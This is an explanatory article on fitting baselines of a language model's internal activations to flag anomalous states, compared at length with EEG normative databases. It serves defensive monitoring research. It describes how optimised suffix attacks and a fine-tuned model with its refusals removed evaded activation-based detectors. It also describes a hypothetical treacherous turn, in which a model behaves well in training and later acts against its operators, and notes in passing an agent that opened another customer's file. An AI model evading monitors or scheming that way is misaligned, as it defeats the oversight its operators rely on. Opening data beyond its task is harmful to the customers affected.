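# Establishing normal baselines of internal activity to flag anomalous model states

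## What a baseline of internal activity is and what it could catch

A baseline of internal activity is a statistical description of the activity inside an AI model while it behaves as intended. Engineers build one by running the model on work it handles well, recording numbers from inside the network and summarising them, for instance by their averages and usual spread. They then compare new activity with that summary and flag whatever lies unusually far from it, so they don't have to specify in advance what a fault will look like. Clinical neurophysiologists similarly compare a patient's brain recording with norms from healthy people. The practice is new for AI models, and most of the evidence comes from open-weight language models, which anyone can download and whose internal activity they can therefore record.

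### The residual stream as a set of measurements

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which here simply means a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on the token's own vector. Neither step overwrites the vector; each adds its result to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in compact form, here in slightly simpler notation:

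h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the attention step adds, and f(ℓ) is what the feed-forward step adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and as the communication channel between layers. The stream is a good place for an engineer to record activity because any result that a later layer uses from an earlier one has to pass through it.

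An activation is any intermediate number the network computes, and the activations that matter most here are those in the residual-stream vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, so a single token yields about 131,000 numbers and a 500-token page about 65 million.

We can treat these vectors as measurements without knowing, at first, what each number stands for. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system, adjusting the weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The 700th coordinate therefore has no built-in meaning, and a value of 2.3 there is neither high nor low by itself. To interpret it, we need to record the same coordinate over many ordinary runs. If those runs have, say, a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then 2.3 lies 3.8 standard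 deviations above the mean, which is its z-score. An anomaly score combines thousands of such comparisons into one number. The same model computes practically the same vectors whenever it reads the same text, so the spread among normal runs comes from the variety of what people ask for.

### Inputs, agent runs and model versions

The suspected anomaly may be a single input, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt engineered to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors that read a model's internals against twelve families of jailbreak. One, MTK, locates each prompt among 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts at every layer, and flags prompts whose path through the layers looks unlike that of harmless ones. (It is not strictly a baseline, because it also uses malicious examples as reference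 points.) The researchers set its threshold on real users' prompts, aiming to flag 5% of the harmless ones. On Llama 3 8B, it then caught 97% of 850 harmful requests, but fewer than 1% of the same requests when they ended in an attack suffix, a string of characters that attackers had optimised to break the model's refusals.

Sometimes a long run goes wrong even though no single input is odd. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools as it goes, can stop before the job is done and still close with a fluent, polite message. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied such silent failures in agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They took the final-layer vector just before each of the agent's actions and computed the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate over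 successful runs only. A new step's score is its typical distance from the mean in standard deviations, and a run's score is that of its most deviant step. Given one failed and one successful run at random, the failed run had the higher score 79% of the time. The equivalent figure was 64% for transcript length and 55% for a comparison of the run's text with the text of successful runs. Many of the failures were agents giving up and handing the customer to a human, which may be an easy kind to spot. On failures without any tool error, the score's figure fell from 79% to 62%.

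A whole model version can be anomalous too. To detect this, the engineer runs the same prompts through versions with different weights, instead of monitoring one model across varying inputs as above. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner for downloaded models whose safety training someone may have altered. It runs matched prompts through the model, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse, and finds the direction in activation space that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. It then compares that direction, and the size of the gap along it, with values stored from the clean model. To pass, a version needs a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a gap that has changed by less than 20%. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B edited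 to remove its tendency to refuse failed, with a similarity of 0.55 and a 41% change in the gap.

Messenger also found that the scanner missed DarkIdol, a fine-tuned copy of the same model that kept both the direction and the gap but complied with 97% of harmful test prompts. The scanner covered middle layers and only three contrasts (harmful against harmless content, attempts to override the model's instructions against legitimate ones, and requests it should refuse against acceptable ones), so a broader recording might have done better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) offers some support for this, citing earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. But no one has shown that every harmful change to a model causes such a shift.

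### Baselines and probes

The main alternative to a baseline is a probe. Engineers make one by labeling activations from runs with and without a known fault, then training a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate and adds up the weighted values. Because it is trained on labels, it can learn to ignore differences of topic, length or language and to detect a fault that moves the activations only slightly, provided the fault moves them in a consistent direction. A baseline has no labels to learn from, so an unusual file format may raise its score more than a lie does.

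A probe cannot be expected to recognise a fault unlike anything in its training data. Tehabsim and colleagues trained one on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. It separated those prompts well in cross-validation, but it did little better than guessing against the suffix attack on Llama 3 8B, and caught none of those attacks at the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Averaged over all twelve families, however, the same probe caught 42% of attacks at a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, while MTK caught 17%.

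A baseline is meant for faults that nobody has seen yet, for which there are no labels. Erik Jenner (2024) observes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that with labels on the suspect data, the task would become ordinary supervised learning. Working without labels does not always reduce accuracy. In Naagarajan and Streif's agent experiments, a supervised probe on the activations scored lower than the plain distance from normal. That result comes from one corpus, and the suffix results show how much performance depends on the fault.

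A baseline can miss some faults. If a fault is already present in the runs that define normal, it will be treated as normal. A fault will also go unnoticed if it shifts the activations by less than they ordinarily vary between requests. And an attacker can sometimes make harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations, a weakness that Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute to every method that works on activations alone. Even when a baseline raises an alarm, the score doesn't identify the problem, so someone still has to find out what happened.

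### The diamond and the cameras

In AI safety, the idea goes back to Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In 2022 he proposed what he called mechanistic anomaly detection in the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, described the aim as detecting bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

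Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch it, and an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the model may predict the same reassuring picture whether the diamond is still there or a robber has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras.

The proposed remedy starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers look for the normal reason for the model's prediction in those cases, which is roughly that the cameras pick up light from a stable object. When the model again predicts a safe-looking diamond, they test whether it does so for the same reason. A prediction that depends on the tampering fails the test, even though the predicted picture is identical. This differs from looking for odd inputs because, as Christiano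 notes, a model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous input abnormally.

He hoped the method would also detect a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves its own ends, then acts against its operators once it expects to succeed. Both behaviors may involve the same parts of the network, but he expected different mechanisms to drive them. That expectation is less secure here than in the diamond case, because a model that was weighing its own advantage all along would also have done so in the cases used to define normal activity. Perhaps only the result of that calculation changes when the model turns against its operators.

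This approach assumes that an output produced for unusual reasons leaves unusual traces inside the model. Christiano wanted to test this with formal explanations of how a model's weights produce its behaviour, but said his group did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. Two years later, Jenner conceded that the field had no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. A statistical baseline is a simpler substitute. It doesn't explain the behaviour, and it can catch an anomaly only if the unusual reason shifts the recorded values far enough to stand out. With DarkIdol, the values did not shift far enough in the layers Messenger recorded. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the assumption with anomalies they had planted and found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

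Even if the bet pays off, unusual is not the same as harmful, an objection Christiano raised himself. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief with some clever defence, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. If the reference cases contain no attempted robberies, the clever defence is as novel as the tampering, and the detector may flag both equally. His partial solution, which remained a sketch, was to use more than one sensor. With a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, an honest defence affects both readings through the single fact that the diamond is safe, whereas a tamperer has to falsify each reading. He also argued that for treacherous turns it may be acceptable to flag everything novel and have people look at it. This is more practical, but the usefulness of a baseline then depends on how many harmless cases those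 people must read for each harmful one.

### Counting the errors

The following table shows 1,000 invented agent runs, with error rates close to those Naagarajan and Streif report. The monitor flags every run whose anomaly score exceeds a fixed threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Normal runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All runs | 127 | 873 | 1,000 |

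The base rate is the share of all runs that are anomalous, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalous runs that the monitor flags, here 32 of 50, or 64%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal runs that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are anomalous, here 32 of 127, or 25%. About three in four alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor flags only 10% of normal runs.

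Precision depends heavily on the base rate of anomalies. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were anomalous, the same monitor would flag about 6 of them along with 99 normal ones, so its precision would drop to about 6%. Naagarajan and Streif report the same drop, from 25% to 6%, and recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomalous run scores higher than a random normal one. It does not depend on any threshold, so it cannot be read from the table. With 50 anomalous and 950 normal runs, there are 47,500 possible pairs, and Naagarajan and Streif's figure of 79%, an AUROC of 0.787, would mean that the anomalous run scores higher in about 37,400 of them. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

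A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost every attack at the threshold where it is used. On Llama 3 8B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against the standard form of the suffix attack, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% FPR it caught one attack in 500. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few highest-scoring ones, which determine the threshold. On Llama 2, most of the attack scores lay in a narrow band just below the threshold, so when Tehabsim and colleagues let the measured FPR rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, the share of attacks caught rose from 11% to 100%.

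## How clinical neurophysiology decides what is normal

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together, usually through electrodes on the scalp. Neurophysiologists sort the rhythms in the recording into bands by frequency in hertz (Hz, cycles per second): delta from about 1 to 4 Hz, theta from 4 to 8, alpha from 8 to 13, beta from 13 to 30, and gamma above that. Traditionally, a specialist reads the recording by eye. Since the 1970s, quantitative EEG has also compared a patient's measurements with those of healthy people. Its developers had to decide whose activity counts as normal and how to express a patient's distance from it. Engineers who want a baseline for an AI model face the same decisions.

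### Two hundred and eleven people in Havana

*Resting State Healthy EEG* (Bosch-Bayard, Galan and colleagues, 2020) describes a norm that Cuban researchers built in Havana between 1988 and 1990. They picked more than 600 people aged 5 to 80 by a partly random procedure, and nurses took a detailed medical history from those who agreed to take part. The team excluded about 65% of its recruits, leaving 211 people. Epilepsy and schizophrenia ruled a person out, but so did frequent headaches, stuttering, high blood pressure, a family history of epilepsy, or smoking more than 20 cigarettes a day.

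Specialists then looked at the recordings and rejected any with an abnormal background rhythm. But if a team removes healthy people because their EEG looks odd, the remaining recordings vary too little, and the next healthy person with the same oddity will seem abnormal. The Cuban team wanted to sample the normal population rather than a "supernormal" one, so it reduced this risk by keeping people who had no alpha peak, which is unusual but harmless when nothing else is wrong.

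A person's state also affects the recording. Alpha fades and theta grows when a person is drowsy, and *Quantitative electroencephalography as a next-generation tool in neurodiagnostics* (Kopańska, Trojniak and Pachalska, 2026) warns that someone reading the EEG can mistake this for the slowing that comes with neurodegeneration. The Cuban team therefore recorded in the morning, after asking people to sleep for at least eight hours and to avoid alcohol, coffee, black tea, chocolate and soda the day before. Staff watched them throughout to keep them awake. The team also kept eyes-closed and eyes-open recordings separate, because alpha shrinks when the eyes open.

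Blinks and clenched jaws also produce voltages, and muscle voltages are often larger than the brain's own. So specialists inspected each recording by eye and picked 24 clean segments of 2.56 seconds, about a minute in total. A Fourier transform then split the signal into its component frequencies and gave the power, or strength, of each. Measuring 49 frequencies at each of 19 electrodes produced 931 power values per person per state. The team lacked the storage to keep the original traces, so nobody can now study how those signals changed from moment to moment.

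### From power to a z-score

Raw power is a poor scale for judging how unusual a reading is, because it cannot fall below zero but is sometimes very high. Taking logarithms makes its distribution roughly bell-shaped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base-10 logarithm of alpha power at one electrode has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 among healthy people. The typical power is then 10 units. A person with four times that power, 40 units, has a logarithm of 1.6, and a person with a quarter of it, 2.5 units, has a logarithm of 0.4. Both are two standard deviations from the mean, so they count as equally unusual.

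Logarithms also make it easier to correct for differences in measurement. A thick skull or a different amplifier can shrink every power value by the same factor, which becomes a constant shift on a log scale. The Cuban researchers estimate this shift as the person's average log power and subtract it. This correction would also remove the effect of a disorder that raised power everywhere by the same factor.

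Healthy brain activity changes strongly with age. With eyes closed, the alpha peak at the back of the head is near 9 Hz in Cuban children aged 5 to 7 and near 10.5 Hz in adults aged 20 to 25, and it slows again after 60. A 9 Hz peak that is normal for a six-year-old would therefore be slow for a young adult. Separate norms for each age band can change abruptly at the boundaries, so people aged 49.9 and 50.1 may be compared with quite different norms, as Ko, Park and colleagues point out in *Quantitative Electroencephalogram Standardization* (2021). Age bands also split the data into small groups. Some Cuban age groups had only about eight people, and a standard deviation estimated from eight people is typically off by about a quarter.

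Both teams instead fitted equations that give the mean and standard deviation as functions of age, so that people of neighbouring ages inform each other's norms. Bosch-Bayard, Aubert-Vazquez and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative EEG Toolbox for the MNI Neuroinformatics Ecosystem*, released the Cuban equations as open software. For each electrode and frequency, the score is:

z = (log P − μ(age)) / σ(age)

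Here P is the patient's power, and μ(age) and σ(age) are the mean and standard deviation that the equations predict for healthy people of that age. By a common convention, a score above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as abnormal. If the distribution is bell-shaped, 5% of healthy people fall outside those limits on any one measurement.

Researchers disagree about whether sex belongs in the equations. The Cuban group reports no difference between the sexes, whereas Ko and colleagues, who kept 1,289 of 1,797 Korean participants after screening, fitted males and females separately. Their evidence that this improves detection is thin. It consists of three patients' brain maps, in which the sex-specific norm seemed to pick out the expected regions more clearly. All four authors also have ties to iMediSync, whose software processed the recordings. Still, any factor that shifts normal activity but is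 missing from the equations widens the normal spread, which makes small faults harder to detect.

*Analysis of Clinical Characteristics, Background, and Paroxysmal Activity in EEG* (Santiago-Rodríguez and Zaldívar-Uribe, 2021) applied the Cuban norms to 41 patients with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy. Visual inspection found an abnormal background rhythm in 13 patients, while the ±1.96 limits flagged too little delta power in 31 and too much beta power in 22. The paper concludes that the norms reveal abnormalities that visual inspection misses. This may be right, but the study did not score healthy volunteers in the same way, and with dozens of scores per patient, some will cross the limits by chance.

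### A norm for the inside of the brain

When drugs fail to control epilepsy, surgeons may remove the tissue that causes the seizures. To find it, they sometimes place electrodes inside the skull for several days. A norm would help them interpret these recordings too, but healthy people don't have electrodes implanted in their brains. Taylor, Papasavvas and colleagues therefore built a norm from patients with epilepsy, using only the parts of their brains that seemed healthy (*Normative brain mapping of interictal intracranial EEG to localize epileptogenic tissue*, 2022).

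They started with 234 patients in a memory study and used 70 seconds of each patient's recording during quiet wakefulness. They dropped every contact (a single recording point on an electrode) that lay in a lesion, in white matter, or where seizures began or first spread. They assigned the remaining 21,598 contacts to 128 brain regions. At each contact they computed the power in the five bands, took logarithms and rescaled the five values to sum to one, so the values describe the mix of rhythms and not their overall strength. They averaged each patient's contacts within a region, so each patient counted once per region.

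Taylor and colleagues then scored 62 other patients, all from a London hospital. For region i and band j:

z(i, j) = (x(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / σ(i, j)

Here x is the patient's relative band power, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the same region and band in the normative group. A fault might disturb any band in either direction, so the team defined a region's abnormality as its largest absolute z across the five bands.

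Patient 1216 had electrodes in 18 of the 128 regions. The traces from two of these regions looked much alike by eye. One region, in the left temporal lobe and far from where the seizures began, had a largest absolute z-score of 1.04. The seizures began in the other region, in the left occipital lobe at the back of the brain, which scored 2.99 because of its theta power. Surgeons removed the occipital region and some of its neighbours, and the patient was free of seizures at follow-up.

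To test the method on the whole group, the researchers looked at whether surgeons had left the most abnormal tissue in place. For each patient they computed an AUROC, here the chance that a random spared region was more abnormal than a random removed one. It was 0.14 for patient 1216 and 0.96 for patient 910, whose most abnormal regions stayed in place and whose seizures continued. A year after surgery, 33 of the 62 patients were free of disabling seizures, and the per-patient values separated them from the other 29 with an AUROC of 0.75.

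Relative band power separated the groups only when the team compared it with normal activity. Without that comparison, the AUCs for the five bands lay between 0.39 and 0.57, and none differed significantly from chance. Removal of regions with spikes, the sharp waves that clinicians look for between seizures, did not separate the groups either.

Still, 0.75 is too low to plan an operation on, and recordings from other times of day gave 0.67 and 0.71. The result also comes mainly from the patients who did badly. Their spared tissue was clearly more abnormal than the tissue the surgeons removed, but in the patients who did well, the removed tissue was not significantly more abnormal than the rest. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seizures that start elsewhere can make a region abnormal.

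Treating the activity recorded by the 21,598 contacts as normal is also an assumption. All 234 people had epilepsy, so any brain-wide change caused by the disease or its treatment became part of the norm. *Normative brain mapping using scalp EEG and potential clinical application* (Janiukstyte, Owen and colleagues, 2023) partly checks this by comparing the intracranial map with a map of band power from scalp recordings of 17 healthy volunteers. The two maps correlated positively in every band except gamma, where the correlation was −0.42, perhaps because the skull weakens fast rhythms before they reach the scalp.

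Gallagher, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the same assumption in *The sixth sense*, with 2,304 contacts from 144 patients, and used the resulting norm to predict whether a patient's seizures start in a single place. Among 101 patients, electrode spacing alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.68, because surgeons spread electrodes more widely when they suspect several sources. A model that combined a preoperative clinical score with the spatial spread of abnormal activity reached 0.79. Only the improvement over what the clinicians already knew can be credited to the norm.

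### Stability over several days

A single minute of recording might catch the brain in an unusual state. In *Temporal stability of intracranial electroencephalographic abnormality maps for localizing epileptogenic tissue*, Wang, Schroeder and colleagues (2023) examined this in 39 patients from the same London hospital, using more than 4,800 hours of recordings. They built a norm from 249 patients, cut the long recordings into 30-second windows and compared spared with removed tissue in each. In 28 of the 39 patients, the comparison gave the same result in at least 80% of windows. Each patient's median over the whole recording separated those who became seizure-free from the others with an AUC of 0.69. Windows within an hour of a seizure gave a similar AUC of 0.71.

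Individual regions still fluctuated, and in some patients the fluctuations followed the time of day. Wang and colleagues had a norm only for relaxed wakefulness, and they expect separate norms for sleep and other states to make the scores more specific. They also found that the choice of windows matters more than the length of the recording. Five windows drawn at random predicted the outcome of surgery better than one, with little gain beyond 30. Adding consecutive windows barely helped, presumably because the brain is in the same state in neighbouring windows.

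### How many people a norm needs

Medical laboratories also have to decide what is normal, and for blood tests they use a reference interval, the range that contains the middle 95% of results from healthy people. EP28-A3c, a guideline of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, recommends testing at least 120 healthy people to establish an interval, and another 120 for each subgroup that needs its own. When 120 results are sorted, the third lowest and third highest are the limits, whatever the shape of the distribution. About 120 is the smallest number that allows a 90% confidence interval around each limit.

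Few laboratories can recruit that many people for every test, so most borrow an interval from a manufacturer or another laboratory. Under the guideline, they can verify it with 20 local healthy people. If no more than two of the 20 fall outside the interval, the laboratory may adopt it, and if more do, it should test another 20. This check can detect an interval that is badly wrong, but it often misses one that is moderately wrong. A correct interval, with 5% of local people outside it, passes the first round about 92% of the time, but an interval with 10% outside still passes about 68% of the time.

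EEG norms use far fewer than 120 people per group. The Cuban sample covers the whole lifespan with 211 people, and Wang and colleagues kept any brain region with data from at least five people in the normative group. Such small numbers suffice only because the researchers assume a bell curve and estimate just its mean and standard deviation. The most extreme scores matter most for raising an alarm, but a small sample contains few or none of them, so estimates of how rare they are depend on the assumed curve.

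### Disagreement between databases and between sites

Clinicians who buy a norm can choose among several, and the choice affects the result. Lorensen and Dickson (2003), in *Quantitative EEG Normative Databases*, compared four that were then in use:

| Database | People | Delta band (Hz) | Beta band (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudspeth | 31 | 0.5–3.5 | 13–22 |
| John | 386 and 120 (two studies) | 1.5–3.5 | 12.5–25 |
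| Sterman-Kaiser | 135 | 1–3 | 12–15 and 15–20 |
| Thatcher | 625 | 0–2 | 13–22 |

Their exclusion rules also differed. Half of the Sterman-Kaiser sample were students and laboratory staff, a quarter were Air Force personnel, and 80% were male. More than twenty years later, Kopańska and colleagues still list inclusion criteria, processing and hardware among the reasons databases give different z-scores.

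Direct comparisons nevertheless report high correlations. *The Resting State of Taiwan EEG Normative Database* cites correlations of 0.757 to 0.979 between z-scores from two commercial databases, NeuroGuide and BrainDx, and of 0.94 between NeuroGuide and a third, qEEG-Pro. Ko and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between their Korean norms and qEEG-Pro. But a high correlation shows only that two databases rank people similarly. If every patient's z-score were one point higher in one database than in the other, the correlation would be perfect, but with a cutoff of 2, a patient who scored 2.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second would count as abnormal only in the first.

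The qEEG-Pro norm is also unusual in whom it includes. According to qEEG-Pro's *QEEG database comparisons*, the recordings come from clients who were about to start neurofeedback, a treatment in which people practise changing their own EEG. The correlation with NeuroGuide suggests that comparing patients with a large group of people seeking treatment ranks them much as comparing them with a screened healthy group does. But the correlation can't show whether the norm's spread is too wide, and too wide a spread would lead clinicians to miss mild abnormalities.

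Pooling data from many sites gives larger samples, but differences in equipment and procedures between sites also shift the measurements, which is known as a batch effect. *Back to the Future of qEEG* (Bosch-Bayard, Guerrero-Sauzameda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 1,564 healthy people from 9 countries, made with 12 different EEG systems. Every site in the multinational dataset described in *Lifespan brain age prediction based on multiple EEG oscillatory features* computed its spectra with the same script, which harmonised some of the data processing before any statistical correction. To remove remaining differences of scale, the 2026 study divides each power value by the mean power at the same electrode between 0.39 and 19.11 Hz. This cancels any constant factor from the skull, the electrode or the amplifier, even if the recording device is unknown. The range stops below 20 Hz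 because the filters of different devices diverge above that, and a single factor can't correct a difference that varies with frequency. It also can't correct for differences in artefact removal, which some sites did by eye and others by algorithm. The researchers list this as a limitation.

Another approach is to estimate each site's effect and subtract it. *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers* describes doing this with ComBat, a statistical tool that can remove differences between sites while preserving those associated with age. Otherwise, if a site had recorded mostly older people, the correction might remove real effects of age along with those of the site's equipment. But analysts have to name the factors they want to preserve, so the correction could also remove part of the signature of an unknown disorder that was common at only one site.

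### What carries over to AI models

Much of this procedure transfers to AI models with little change. Engineers also need rules for which runs to exclude, and they need to compare like with like, since a model writing code may differ from the same model summarising a letter as a brain differs with eyes open and closed. If a known factor c, such as the length of the prompt, shifts normal activations, they can treat it as EEG researchers treat age:

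z = (x − μ(c)) / σ(c)

Here x is a recorded activation, and μ(c) and σ(c) are its mean and standard deviation in normal runs with the same value of c. Many high scores are likely to be harmless oddities, like the normal variants that neurophysiologists have often mistaken for disease.

Engineers have some advantages over clinicians. A scalp electrode picks up the blurred sum of activity from millions of cells, and patient 1216's electrodes reached only 18 of 128 regions. With access to a model's weights, engineers can record every activation exactly. They can also run the model again on the same input, or replace one word and see which activations change, whereas a clinician cannot return a brain to an earlier state. Runs are easier to obtain than volunteers, so a team can check a baseline on thousands of new runs where a laboratory makes do with 20 people. Nearly identical prompts would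 add little, though, much like Wang and colleagues' consecutive windows. Storage is still a constraint, and a team that keeps only summaries, as the Cuban researchers did, gives up the chance to measure something else later.

An EEG norm compares one person with other people, whereas a baseline for an AI model usually compares one run with other runs of the same model. This is more like comparing a patient with their own earlier recordings. Attackers may also deliberately make a model's activity look normal, a problem with no counterpart in the clinic.

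Language models can't be compared with one another as directly as brains can, which makes it harder to find a fault that is present in every run of a model. Taylor and colleagues could pool 234 brains because everyone has a left occipital lobe, so measurements from that region correspond across people. Separately trained language models have no such shared anatomy. They start from different random weights, and the axes of each residual stream are arbitrary, so the 700th coordinate of one model has no particular relation to the 700th coordinate of another, even if the two models have the same design and behave alike.

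A two-coordinate example shows how much z-scores can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose that normal activations have a mean of zero in both coordinates, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 1 in the second, and that the two vary independently. A state at (0, 3) then has z-scores of 0 and 3, and stands out. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the same state about 2.1 from zero on each new axis, where normal activations have a standard deviation of about 2.2. Both z-scores are now only about 0.95 in size, so the state no longer stands out, even though neither it nor the model has changed. EEG researchers don't face this ambiguity in the same form, because each electrode has a physical position on the head.

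The methods for harmonising EEG sites adjust the scale of measurements whose locations already match, so they do not solve the problem. Researchers would first need a mapping from one model's coordinates to the other's, which they could try to learn by running both models on the same texts. A fine-tuned copy is an easier case because it inherits the original model's coordinates, although the extra training may shift the activations within them.

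## Choosing the runs that define normal

Engineers need two separate sets of normal runs to build a baseline. They fit the baseline on the reference set, so this set determines how far from normal a new run appears. They then score the calibration set and choose an alarm threshold that flags only a tolerable share of its runs, such as 1%. Both sets should resemble the model's work in deployment and contain none of the faults the monitor is meant to catch. These requirements conflict because nobody has checked real traffic, the most representative source of runs, for those faults.

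### Who certifies a run

The Cuban EEG team had nurses and specialists to decide who was healthy, but engineers with thousands of model runs usually need something quicker, such as a rule applied to the text. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They then had a language model reread 264 replies to reworded harmful requests. Where the request used persuasive framing, the second reading confirmed only 17 of 39 refusals, because models often apologised and then helped in part. The rule also counted 135 replies as answers, of which only 13 gave harmful help. An engineer using this rule would include some harmful runs in the reference set and exclude many harmless ones.

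Automatic graders that judge meaning make mistakes too. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that one such grader had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard, which counted a reply as harmful only if someone could act on it to cause harm.

For agents, engineers can choose runs by outcome, as Naagarajan and Streif did when they fitted their baseline on successful runs only. This is easy where a database shows whether a refund went through. But the check also accepts a run in which the agent opened another customer's file before issuing the right refund, and it rejects harmless runs in which the customer left. If a team drops all of those harmless runs, abandoned chats will later look abnormal.

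Human review is slow but handles hard cases better. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They had security experts label harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach happened. A team with less expert time can apply an automatic check to every run and have people read a random sample of those that pass.

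### Which traffic to sample

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fitted a baseline on 200 clean runs, recording how each layer changed the residual stream at the end of the prompt. A baseline from general instruction prompts did not carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code. When fitted on only 80 clean runs from the right domain, the method caught every text instruction the researchers had hidden in emails and code questions, but it also flagged 13% to 19% of clean inputs.

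The calibration runs must be separate from the reference runs. A reference run helped set the mean it is compared with, so it scores lower than an equally ordinary new run, and a threshold based on such scores is too low. The effect can be extreme with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the recorded numbers vary together. If engineers fit its plain version on 200 runs of 4,096 numbers each, every reference run gets exactly the same score, so they can't use those scores to estimate how widely new normal runs will vary.

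When normal runs are scarce, engineers can refit the baseline without one run, score that run, and repeat this for every run. Min and colleagues used this leave-one-out method with a target of 10% false alarms, but in their tests on four models the average rates ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. They attribute the excess to the small sample, but chance alone would probably have put some of the averages below 10%. Another possible cause is that they left each run out of only the last stage of the fit, so it still contributed to the means and standard deviations of the individual coordinates.

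Near-duplicates can undo the separation if they fall on both sides of the split, so Mishra and colleagues kept each prompt, its rewrites and its near-copies on the same side. Kramár and colleagues went further and took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and for validation from another, so they chose the threshold on traffic from a source not used to train the probe.

### How much the choice of data matters

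Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of both collections on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They tested four detectors that read model internals. Two were MTK and the supervised probe, both described earlier. The third, GradSafe, compares the weight changes that training on a prompt would cause with those for safe and unsafe examples. The fourth, HiddenDetect, measures activity related to refusal. None of the four is a baseline fitted on normal runs alone. For comparison, they added a text check that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is, and they ran everything on twelve families of jailbreak.

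They first set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. On other Dolly prompts, MTK stayed close to that target. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, it flagged 11.6% (on Llama 3) to 27.2% (on Mistral) of harmless prompts. The probe flagged 12% to 20%, and GradSafe 8% to 30%. HiddenDetect did best, flagging 3% to 10%. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

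The excess for MTK and the probe arose partly because their reference data included other Dolly prompts. The calibration prompts therefore got low scores, which lowered the threshold. A calibration set can resemble the reference set too closely even when the two share no prompts. The small sample doesn't explain the excess, since equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK better thresholds.

Low thresholds also made the detectors look better than they were. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 97% of attacks across the twelve families with the threshold set on Dolly, but only 57% with the one set on ToxicChat. The probe's average fell from 95% to 71%.

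The researchers then varied the reference data and reset the threshold each time. On Mistral, when they redrew MTK's reference prompts at random and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of the suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100%. In a more controlled experiment, they replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples shaped like that attack, none of which appeared in the test. The table shows the share of attacks caught, averaged over three versions of the reference set.

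| Model | Suffix attack, before | Suffix attack, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

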